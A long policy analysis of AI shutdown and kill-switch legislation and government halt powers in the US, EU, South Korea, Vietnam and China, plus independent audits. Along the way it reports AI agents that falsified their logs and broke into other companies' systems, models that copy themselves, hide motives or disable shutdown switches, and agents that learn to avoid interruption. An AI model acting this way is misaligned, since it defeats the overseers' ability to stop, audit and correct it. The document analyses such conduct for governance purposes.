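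The two senators' disagreement over timing is harder to settle, and both positions carry risks. A 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence may leave it too late to reduce the risk. For a shutdown capability, this favours acting early, because a company that lacks one in an emergency will probably not have time to build it, whereas building one that is never needed wastes some engineering work.

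The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, addresses organizations that have AI agents operating on their networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for discovering, verifying and controlling agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, a release from Gottheimer's office. The standards would cover how organizations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems and verify who built and operates each one. They would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Such logs might have helped in July, when some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records.

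The standards would explain how an organization can allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time, according to Josh Gottheimer's office. This is the part closest to a shutdown duty, but for most companies it would only be guidance. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

The bill would thus help the party that may be first to notice a runaway agent, as Hugging Face was in July. But an organization that revokes an agent's access protects only its own network, and the agent can keep working elsewhere.

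Gottheimer's office announced the bill's introduction on September 9, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. The House then recessed until after the November elections.

### Where a running agent can be stopped

These proposals require different parties to be able to shut a system down, and the choice of party is important for agents. Perez describes an agent's activity as spread across models, tools, cloud services, deployers, users and downstream systems, so stopping it at one point may leave it running at another. He therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where it can be halted.

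Suppose a chain of garden centres lets an AI agent order its stock. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server and calls a developer's model to decide each step. It has a payment card and logins for the chain's stock database. It misreads a sales forecast and starts ordering thousands of tonnes of compost. Six parties could intervene, but whichever one did, something would still be running.

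| Site of the halt | Who acts, and how | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer cuts off access to the model | The agent's ability to decide on new steps | Orders already placed, purchases the agent has scheduled, and the agent itself if its program can switch to another model |
| Tool | The payment company blocks the card | Card payments | Orders on credit, and the agent's search for another way to pay |
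| Cloud service | The cloud company shuts down the server | The program on that server | Copies on other servers, and orders already placed |
| Deployer | The chain revokes the agent's logins | Access to the chain's own systems | Accounts the agent has opened with suppliers |
| User | A manager cancels the task | That task, if the agent obeys | Tasks from other managers, and work the agent has passed to other agents |
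| Downstream system | A supplier rejects the orders | Deliveries from that supplier | Orders with all other suppliers |

Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorizations, from soft stops, which remove some of its permissions or tools. Blocking the card is a soft stop. It is quick and does little damage if the alarm is false, but the agent can still try something else.

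Each party also knows only part of what is happening. The payment company sees unusual charges but may not know that an agent is making them. The developer sees repeated requests about compost, which look harmless. The manager would recognize the mistake immediately, but she is at home for the weekend.

The order in which things are halted can matter too. Perez compares this with process plants, where trained operators must shut the plant down in stages because an abrupt stop can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. If the cloud company deletes the garden centres' server first, the chain may lose its only list of what the agent has ordered. It would be better to block new orders, save the records, cancel the pending deliveries and then shut down the agent.

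None of the proposals covers all six parties in the table. SB 1047 would have covered the model and the large clusters that might train it. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that offer the largest systems to others, mainly at the level of the model. The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organizations control access to their own networks. None would require the payment company or the suppliers to be able to stop anything, or require anyone to coordinate the six parties.

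### Models that anyone can download

If the developer has published the model's weights, the first row of the table largely no longer applies. The garden centres can run the model on their own computers, so it will keep working whatever the developer does.

The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this problem. It covers companies that make a system available through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which seems to leave out a company that only publishes weights. A cloud company that sold access to somebody else's published model could be covered if it earned enough, but it could shut down only the copies on its own servers. CISA would have to consider how developers make their weights available when it updates the definitions, so it could try to extend the law to developers that only publish weights. Even then, those developers could not shut down copies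 on other people's computers.

Ted Lieu has concentrated on closed-weight models, which developers keep to themselves. In August, he argued that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office. This is a fair reason to start with closed models, where a switch can work. But open-weight models usually improve too, and if they do, a bill that covers only closed models will cover a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

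One alternative is to control the computers rather than the model. Perez proposes an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure layer, for example at cloud companies. This could stop a published model running on rented servers, if someone can find those servers, but not one running on a computer in its user's office. Engineers have also proposed building off-switches into chips, but chips that people already own would not have them.

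A legislature could also prevent the problem by forbidding developers to publish the most dangerous models. The open developers who objected to SB 1047 feared that its shutdown duty would have this effect. A legislature that wants such a ban should enact it openly, after debating what researchers and small companies would lose, rather than impose it through a duty that nobody can perform.

### Whether an agent will accept a stop

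A shutdown switch is of little use if the system can get around it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models may copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and notes that developers and researchers have already caught them trying all three. Most of this evidence comes from tests, but Perez regards the July incident as a sign that such behaviour now also occurs outside them.

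Training an agent to obey a stop command is difficult, and Perez reviews several results that explain why. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid or seek interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly. For example, if someone switches off a cleaning robot whenever it approaches the stairs, the robot misses the reward for finishing the floor, and it may learn to approach the stairs only when nobody is watching. Some learning algorithms, but not all, can be made safe in this respect.

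Benavoli and colleagues pointed out that penalizing an agent for ignoring a stop command may not make it obey. Suppose a designer gives an agent 100 points for completing a task and deducts 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command. The agent will obey as long as its tasks are worth 100 points, but if it finds one worth 5,000, it will score higher by ignoring the command. Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because for any finite penalty there could be a larger reward.

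Their solution is to rank the stop command above everything else. The agent first rules out every action that would disobey the command, then compares the points for the remaining actions. But stopping is safe only if the agent's surroundings can handle it, and obedience cannot guarantee that. Today's language models also learn their behaviour from examples and feedback, so a developer cannot simply write in such a ranking and be sure the model will follow it.

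Thornley found that the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience in pursuing a distant goal, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. Commercial pressure may therefore push developers towards agents that are harder to shut down.

Perez concludes that the law should rely on limits and controls outside the agent, which work without its cooperation. Cutting power to the servers, for example, stops a model whether or not it complies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a capability to stop inference, but it does not require that capability to work without the model's cooperation. A company might therefore try to meet the requirement with a command that the model has learned to obey, and CISA's rule should exclude that.

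### What was missing in past incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents offers some evidence on whether a duty to maintain a shutdown capability would help. It used cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped a system but nobody did, the missing element was either the legal authority or the technical means to intervene.

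In cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, what was missing was mostly the authority to stop the system, while for vehicles, robots and agents it was mostly the technical means. A duty to keep a shutdown switch ready would therefore do little about a deepfake that a website could already delete. It would do more about an agent that nobody can halt, the kind of system that matters most for loss of control.

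Perez also found that people were more likely to stop systems that were more autonomous. This need not conflict with the finding about the lack of technical means to stop agents, which covers only cases where people failed to stop the system. More autonomous systems may be stopped more often because a robot or vehicle that goes wrong attracts attention at once, whereas a biased risk score can go unnoticed for years.

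The study has serious limits. The two language models that coded the incidents may share the same blind spots, although they come from rival companies. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system also requires a hypothetical judgement, often based on a short description. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably leaves out many harms that a company stopped early and never disclosed. The true share of incidents without a stop may therefore be lower. The records also contain little about systems that resist a shutdown, since until recently researchers knew of this behaviour almost entirely from theory and tests.

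## Government powers to order a halt

Seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding provision on halting a system or service. He counted a provision if it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires a company to build in the ability to halt. A rule on suspending a single user's account did not count, because it does not interrupt the system or service. He left out bills, as well as laws on older activities, such as driving, that now also cover AI.

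This method somewhat understates the law's coverage. The forty include company policies and voluntary standards, which could hardly have qualified. They also include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a halt. Perez's table gives those laws a single row, and counting them as one makes the result seven out of 28. But he was generous in counting orders to end a violation whenever a company might have to stop its service to comply.

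Authorities also halt AI systems under laws that the survey leaves out. In Perez's study of incidents, agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58 of the 241 stops, and courts ordered 41. For example, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. But an agency can't stop a coding agent by suspending a permit, because nobody needs a permit to run one.

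Six of the seven instruments give public authorities some power to order a halt. The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, has little to do with loss of control. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed a system's ability to label its output as the law requires.

| Provision | Who can order a halt | When | What the order can stop |
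|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | At the Commission's discretion | A general-purpose model's availability on the market |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authorities | A system presents a risk, or formal defects persist | A system's availability and, through a recall, its use |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | A running system |
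| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach | The breach, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Competent state agencies | A serious incident | A system, temporarily or by recall |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | State authority in charge of AI | Risk of serious harm, for older systems only | A system, temporarily or permanently |
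| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | Cyberspace and other regulators | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | A service |

To compare these powers, suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers emergency calls and dispatches ambulances in a dozen cities. After an update, the agent starts closing calls that it wrongly classifies as trivial. Two callers die before a nurse notices the pattern.

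### The European Union

Emergency dispatch is one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, so the ambulance agent would be a high-risk system. Under Article 79, the national market surveillance authority evaluates a system that may present a risk. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system.

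The authority can set a much shorter deadline than 15 days, but it has to complete its evaluation first. Perez notes that the Act sets no time limit for that decision. The ambulance services would probably stop the agent sooner, because deployers must suspend a system once they have reason to think it presents a risk.

A system can also be dangerous while complying with every rule. In that case, Article 82 obliges the authority to require measures that remove the risk. Under Article 83, the authority can have a system restricted, withdrawn or recalled if it persistently lacks a formal requirement, such as its CE marking or technical documentation, even if it is harmless.

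The EU responds less forcefully to a dangerous system that complies with the rules than to one that breaks them. If one country justifiably restricts a system that breaks the rules, every other member state must restrict it too. If the system complies, the Commission only decides whether the national measure was justified and may propose other measures. The ambulance agent could therefore be out of use in one country but still operating in a neighbouring one.

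None of these articles gives an authority control of the stop button that Article 14 will require. An authority can affect a running system only through a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system that customers already have. According to Perez, Articles 82 and 83 have applied since August 2, 2026. But the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities can find few breaches for now.

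The Commission holds this power over the model underneath the agent. Under Article 93, it can "request" that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Although Article 93 calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for not complying. Perez found no other binding provision in force that covers the model beneath a system.

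Article 93 has two limits. It deals with a model's presence on the market, so the Commission probably could not use it against a research model that the developer never released, like the main one in the July attack. Withdrawing a model also disables every product that depends on it. To stop the ambulance agent this way, the Commission would have to take down thousands of unrelated services, so it will probably use the power only in extreme cases.

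### South Korea

The two deaths would justify faster action in South Korea. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. The agency head does not have to wait for a death or prove that anyone broke a rule.

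But the Act doesn't require anyone to have a shutdown mechanism. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum safety measures, including emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company that never built the mechanism might argue that being unable to activate it is good cause. It might also argue that an abrupt halt would leave a dozen cities without ambulances.

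Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it. The health ministry might wait for the science ministry to act, or both might send conflicting requests. Korean legislators created the power in 2020, and five years later the AI Basic Act mentioned the emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

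Article 40 of the AI Basic Act gives the Minister of Science and ICT a slower power. The minister can investigate when a breach of the Act's safety duties is discovered, reported or suspected, and then order the company to stop or correct it. For example, a company that offers high-impact AI without human supervision might have to stop offering it until it appoints a supervisor. The minister can only give this order if there is a breach, so it would be little help if the ambulance company had followed the rules and the agent had failed anyway.

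### Vietnam

Perez thinks Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence assigns responsibility for stopping an AI system more completely than the other national laws he surveyed. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident. When necessary, state agencies can require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment, whether or not the company has failed to act. In the example, the nurse's report could lead to a suspension that day if the agency considered two deaths a serious incident.

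Article 35 gives the authority a broader power over systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026. Their operators have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can have a system suspended or permanently shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

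Oddly, the authority can stop the ambulance agent before anyone dies if it was already running in February 2026, but has to wait for a serious incident under Article 12 if a competitor launched the same agent in April. The power to act on risk alone will also lapse when the transition ends, though agents will probably be more capable by then.

### China

China's suspension powers come from rules written mainly to control content and protect consumers. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators usually begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the violation by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the violation or the circumstances are serious. If the service is foreign, the cyberspace authority can ask other bodies to take technical measures,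 presumably blocking it.

The 2026 measures cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new registrations, and can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) even when the violation harms people's lives or health, so the main deterrent for a large company would be losing the service.

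These powers could stop a chatbot that encourages self-harm. They are poorly suited to an agent that copies itself to other servers, because ending a public service doesn't stop the copies. They would also be hard to apply to the ambulance agent, because its fault lies in what it does with calls rather than what it says to callers. Apart from this duty to keep records, Perez found no binding rule in force that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system.

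### The June 2026 export-control directive

No US AI statute lets an official halt a running system, but in June 2026 the government caused two models to be halted worldwide within days of their release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. In Fable 5, programs called classifiers sorted requests by type and diverted any about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from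 everyone.

The legal basis remains unclear. The government described the directive as an export-control measure and cited national-security authorities, but it has not published the document. Export controls govern who may receive sensitive technology, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a product is too dangerous for anyone to use. The government said it was concerned that someone had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, but the directive did not bar Americans, who could have exploited that method as easily as foreigners.

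Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders had no good way to judge who was right.

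The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who has no such interest, has made a similar criticism. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government validated the fix. By June 26 the government had begun to loosen its restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the directive. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. The delay was made under voluntary agreements, so the government did not need to issue an order.

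Foreign governments noticed how much of the world's access to AI now depends on the US government. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. A day later, two members of Congress introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title.

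### Emergency orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

Sponsors presented the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) partly as a response to the June directive. In the announcement, Ted Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power to order a halt and require companies to maintain a shutdown capability.

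The Secretary would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto an order. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One of the four kinds of covered incident is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other three kinds, which include interference with a shutdown and concealment from a monitoring system, require no harm.

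Even if the company behind the ambulance agent is large enough for the bill to apply, the two deaths don't meet the threshold of ten. But if the agent also hid the closed calls from the company's monitoring system, the Secretary could act immediately. What counts as concealment may therefore matter more in practice than the thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million that most accounts of the bill mention.

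The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary might suspend the agent in one city, cut off a particular pattern of use, or have the company shut the whole system down. As soon as practicable, the company would have to:

- Preserve the model's weights and telemetry, meaning the data recorded about its operation.
- Notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them.
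- Confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

CISA would then check compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This improves on the EU's rules, which, as Perez points out, don't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. But according to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. If the company could not stop the agent, the government could punish the company but could not take over.

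#### Review and penalties

The company has two days after receiving the order to ask the Secretary, who issued it, to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is refused. The order stays in force in the meantime, so the company could be shut down for a week before its request is decided.

The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A week's delay may be acceptable when people are dying, but it is harder to justify when an agent is alleged to have concealed a harmless action.

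After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. By comparison, a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, the minimum for the bill to apply, makes less than $1.4 million a day from them. The Secretary would have to consider the seriousness of the violation and the company's good faith when setting the fine. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General for a lawsuit.

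#### Whether the bill fits the cases behind it

As written, the bill before the U.S. Congress may not address the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, although Ted Lieu's office claims that it addresses both those and the problems behind the June directive. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing and models that a company doesn't offer to outsiders.

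The June case fits the emergency provision little better. The government was concerned that a user could get around Fable's safeguards, not that Fable would escape its developer's control. It could have argued that a model answering a forbidden request pursues a goal its developer did not intend. But it disclosed only a method of getting around the safeguards, and the bill requires an incident that has already happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, described the power as covering systems that pose "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the emergency provision is narrower than his description.

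Two other proposals would let the government act earlier. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. This power would suit an incident like July's better because it would cover development as well as use. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

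Lieu's bill may have the best-placed sponsor. House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November, so from January he will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The case against a government switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials would misuse the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandatory switch over any information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises First Amendment concerns about free speech. The article compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because government control of the internet might have threatened speech and created a single point of failure.

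The comparison is only partly fair, because an order under H.R. 9917 would depend on how a system behaved, and the bill gives no power to halt a model over the opinions in its output. But shutting down a model that millions of people use would end a great deal of lawful speech. The bill would also exempt from freedom of information laws the non-public information that companies submit, so the public might never see the evidence behind an order, though Congress would get a report on each one.

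Lieu answers that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June directive strengthens this argument, because it shows that the government can already cause a halt without publishing its reasons. That power would remain whether or not the bill passes, since nothing in the bill prevents an administration from using export controls again. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only one for such emergencies before anyone could rely on its safeguards.

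A second dispute is over what should trigger a halt. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security but is less clear on the other two questions. An official could read "concealment" to cover a model that omits an embarrassing detail from a log, and the duty of proportionality would then be the main protection against a drastic order.

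Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, and the bill would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident. An order might still help against an agent that keeps operating for weeks, or against a company that knows about the danger and refuses to act.

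He is less convincing about the attack itself, which he describes as a system doing what someone directed it to do. OpenAI had told the agents to find weaknesses, but not in another company's live systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that a person who did the same would have committed a felony, and notes that the agents used exposed logins to get into at least four other services.

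Thierer also warns of "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to do better. He adds that American law does not bind Chinese developers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust agents that somebody can stop. Both predictions are plausible, but neither man offers much evidence. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the question was about companies' ability to shut down their systems rather than the government's power to order a shutdown.

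#### Security and dependent services

Attackers can target a shutdown mechanism. An opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip designed to let the US government obtain its keys. H.R. 9917 would not give the government a key, so the parallel is loose. Yet a criminal who could forge a shutdown order, or steal the credentials of the employee who carries it out, could turn off the ambulance agent in a dozen cities. Perez therefore wants companies to authenticate every stop command and verify that its sender is authorized to give it.

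A genuine order could do the same damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to concerns about continuity for businesses that rely on a model the government might shut down. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) expresses the fear more dramatically in its title.

The sponsors' main reply is that the government could order a slowdown before a full shutdown. But the bill protects dependent services less than this suggests. It requires the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capability. It does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident. The company does not have to notify its customers until it receives the order, so an ambulance service might learn about the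 halt only when its phones stopped working.

Congress could fix this with a sentence that requires the Secretary to weigh the harm of a halt against the harm of the incident. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running without AI. For the ambulance services, that could mean a paper map, a radio and enough trained dispatchers on call. These backups would be expensive, but without them an official may hesitate to stop an agent that is killing people.

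### Who decides that a system can run again

Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. H.R. 9917 has the same gap. Its orders have no expiry date, and it sets no conditions for lifting them. A company can ask for reconsideration only in the first 48 hours, so one that fixed its agent on the third day would have no formal way to prove it except by going to court.

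The June case is a rough model, though no statute required any of its steps. The government identified a defect, Anthropic fixed it, the government tested the fix, and access returned in stages. This process works less well when nobody understands the defect. Anthropic had one demonstrated method to block, but the ambulance company might find only that the agent had become worse at judging calls, with no single error to repair.

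Perez proposes that each emergency order give its reasons, identify the activity to stop, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary. The order would also specify the conditions for resuming operation and who may certify that the company has met them.

Automatic expiry would be the most useful of these changes, because it would require the government to justify a continued halt with fresh evidence. But if the order expires while investigators are still working out why the agent closed the calls, the company could legally switch the agent back on. A legislature could prevent this by letting the authority renew the order if the cause is still unknown, with a court reviewing each renewal.

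## Independent audits and outside testing

Officials deciding whether to halt a model or let it run again depend mostly on what the developer reports. An independent audit could provide a second source of evidence. Illinois is the first US state to require one, and the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to outside testing. California has chosen to regulate auditors first, while the federal government relies on voluntary agreements.

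An "audit" can mean checking whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework, or testing whether a model is dangerous. Heron, the invented model, copied itself to a rented server in 45 of 100 attempts. Suppose its developer's framework commits the company to extra monitoring for any model that succeeds more than 40 times. A compliance auditor would read the test records, confirm the result and check that the company added the monitoring. If it did, she could truthfully report full compliance, even if the monitoring would miss a real escape. An outside evaluator would run her own replication tests, and might find that Heron succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts when it has better tools.

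Neither an audit nor an outside test can prove that people will keep control of Heron. If Heron copies itself during a test, that shows it has the ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester chose the wrong tools or that Heron held back. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. A compliance auditor can reach firmer conclusions, but only about the company's conduct, not the model's.

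### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois followed California and New York in imposing safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, which the act defines by California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

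The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers its owners and contact details, not the safety of its models. From January 1, 2028, the act also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor every year. A company that first meets the thresholds after that date has 90 days to comply.

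The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the company to follow its framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported them. The auditor would still look at how the company responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that.

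The framework must also describe the company's approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the act does not clearly require the company to use any. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer whose models no outsider had tested. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is true of a company's procedures but much less so of its models.

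#### Independence, access and publication

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

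The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to test Heron would have to argue that the audit required it. The developer can make her read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict her notes. These limits are sensible for documents that would help someone steal a model, but they also make it harder for her to defend an unwelcome finding later.

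The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

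The officials who enforce the law therefore normally see the redacted version too. California's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general demand the unredacted report. The Illinois act does exempt unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit. A company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

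A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The same penalties apply to a company that breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. An unfavourable report is not an offence in itself, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the company broke its framework.

### California's rules for auditors

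Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, and the final text of SB 813 states this expressly (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. They can charge market rates to the companies they assess. Every year, they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any funding changes relevant to their independence.

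Developers would have one legal reason to hire such an organization. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard would be relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits may want that evidence, but one with something to hide can decline the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final act has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

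Under AB 1405, only auditors registered with the state may sell or conduct audits of the controls that state law requires for an AI system (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This rule and the public registry begin on January 1, 2029. Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Their reports must disclose what they could not examine, including gaps in their access, which would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

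The rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while working on the audit, so an auditor can apply the day after finishing. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

Illinois will require audits but will have no official register of auditors, while California will have a register but no audit requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but legislators dropped that requirement. If they restore it after 2029, registered auditors will be available to do the work.

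### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code

The Code of Practice comes closer than either state to requiring outsiders to test the model itself. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, including loss of control, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and it may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. A company with that data could train its model to pass the tests.

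The Code makes one exception for models that a company considers "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and another for a company that searched early and found nobody qualified. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A company using this second exception must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

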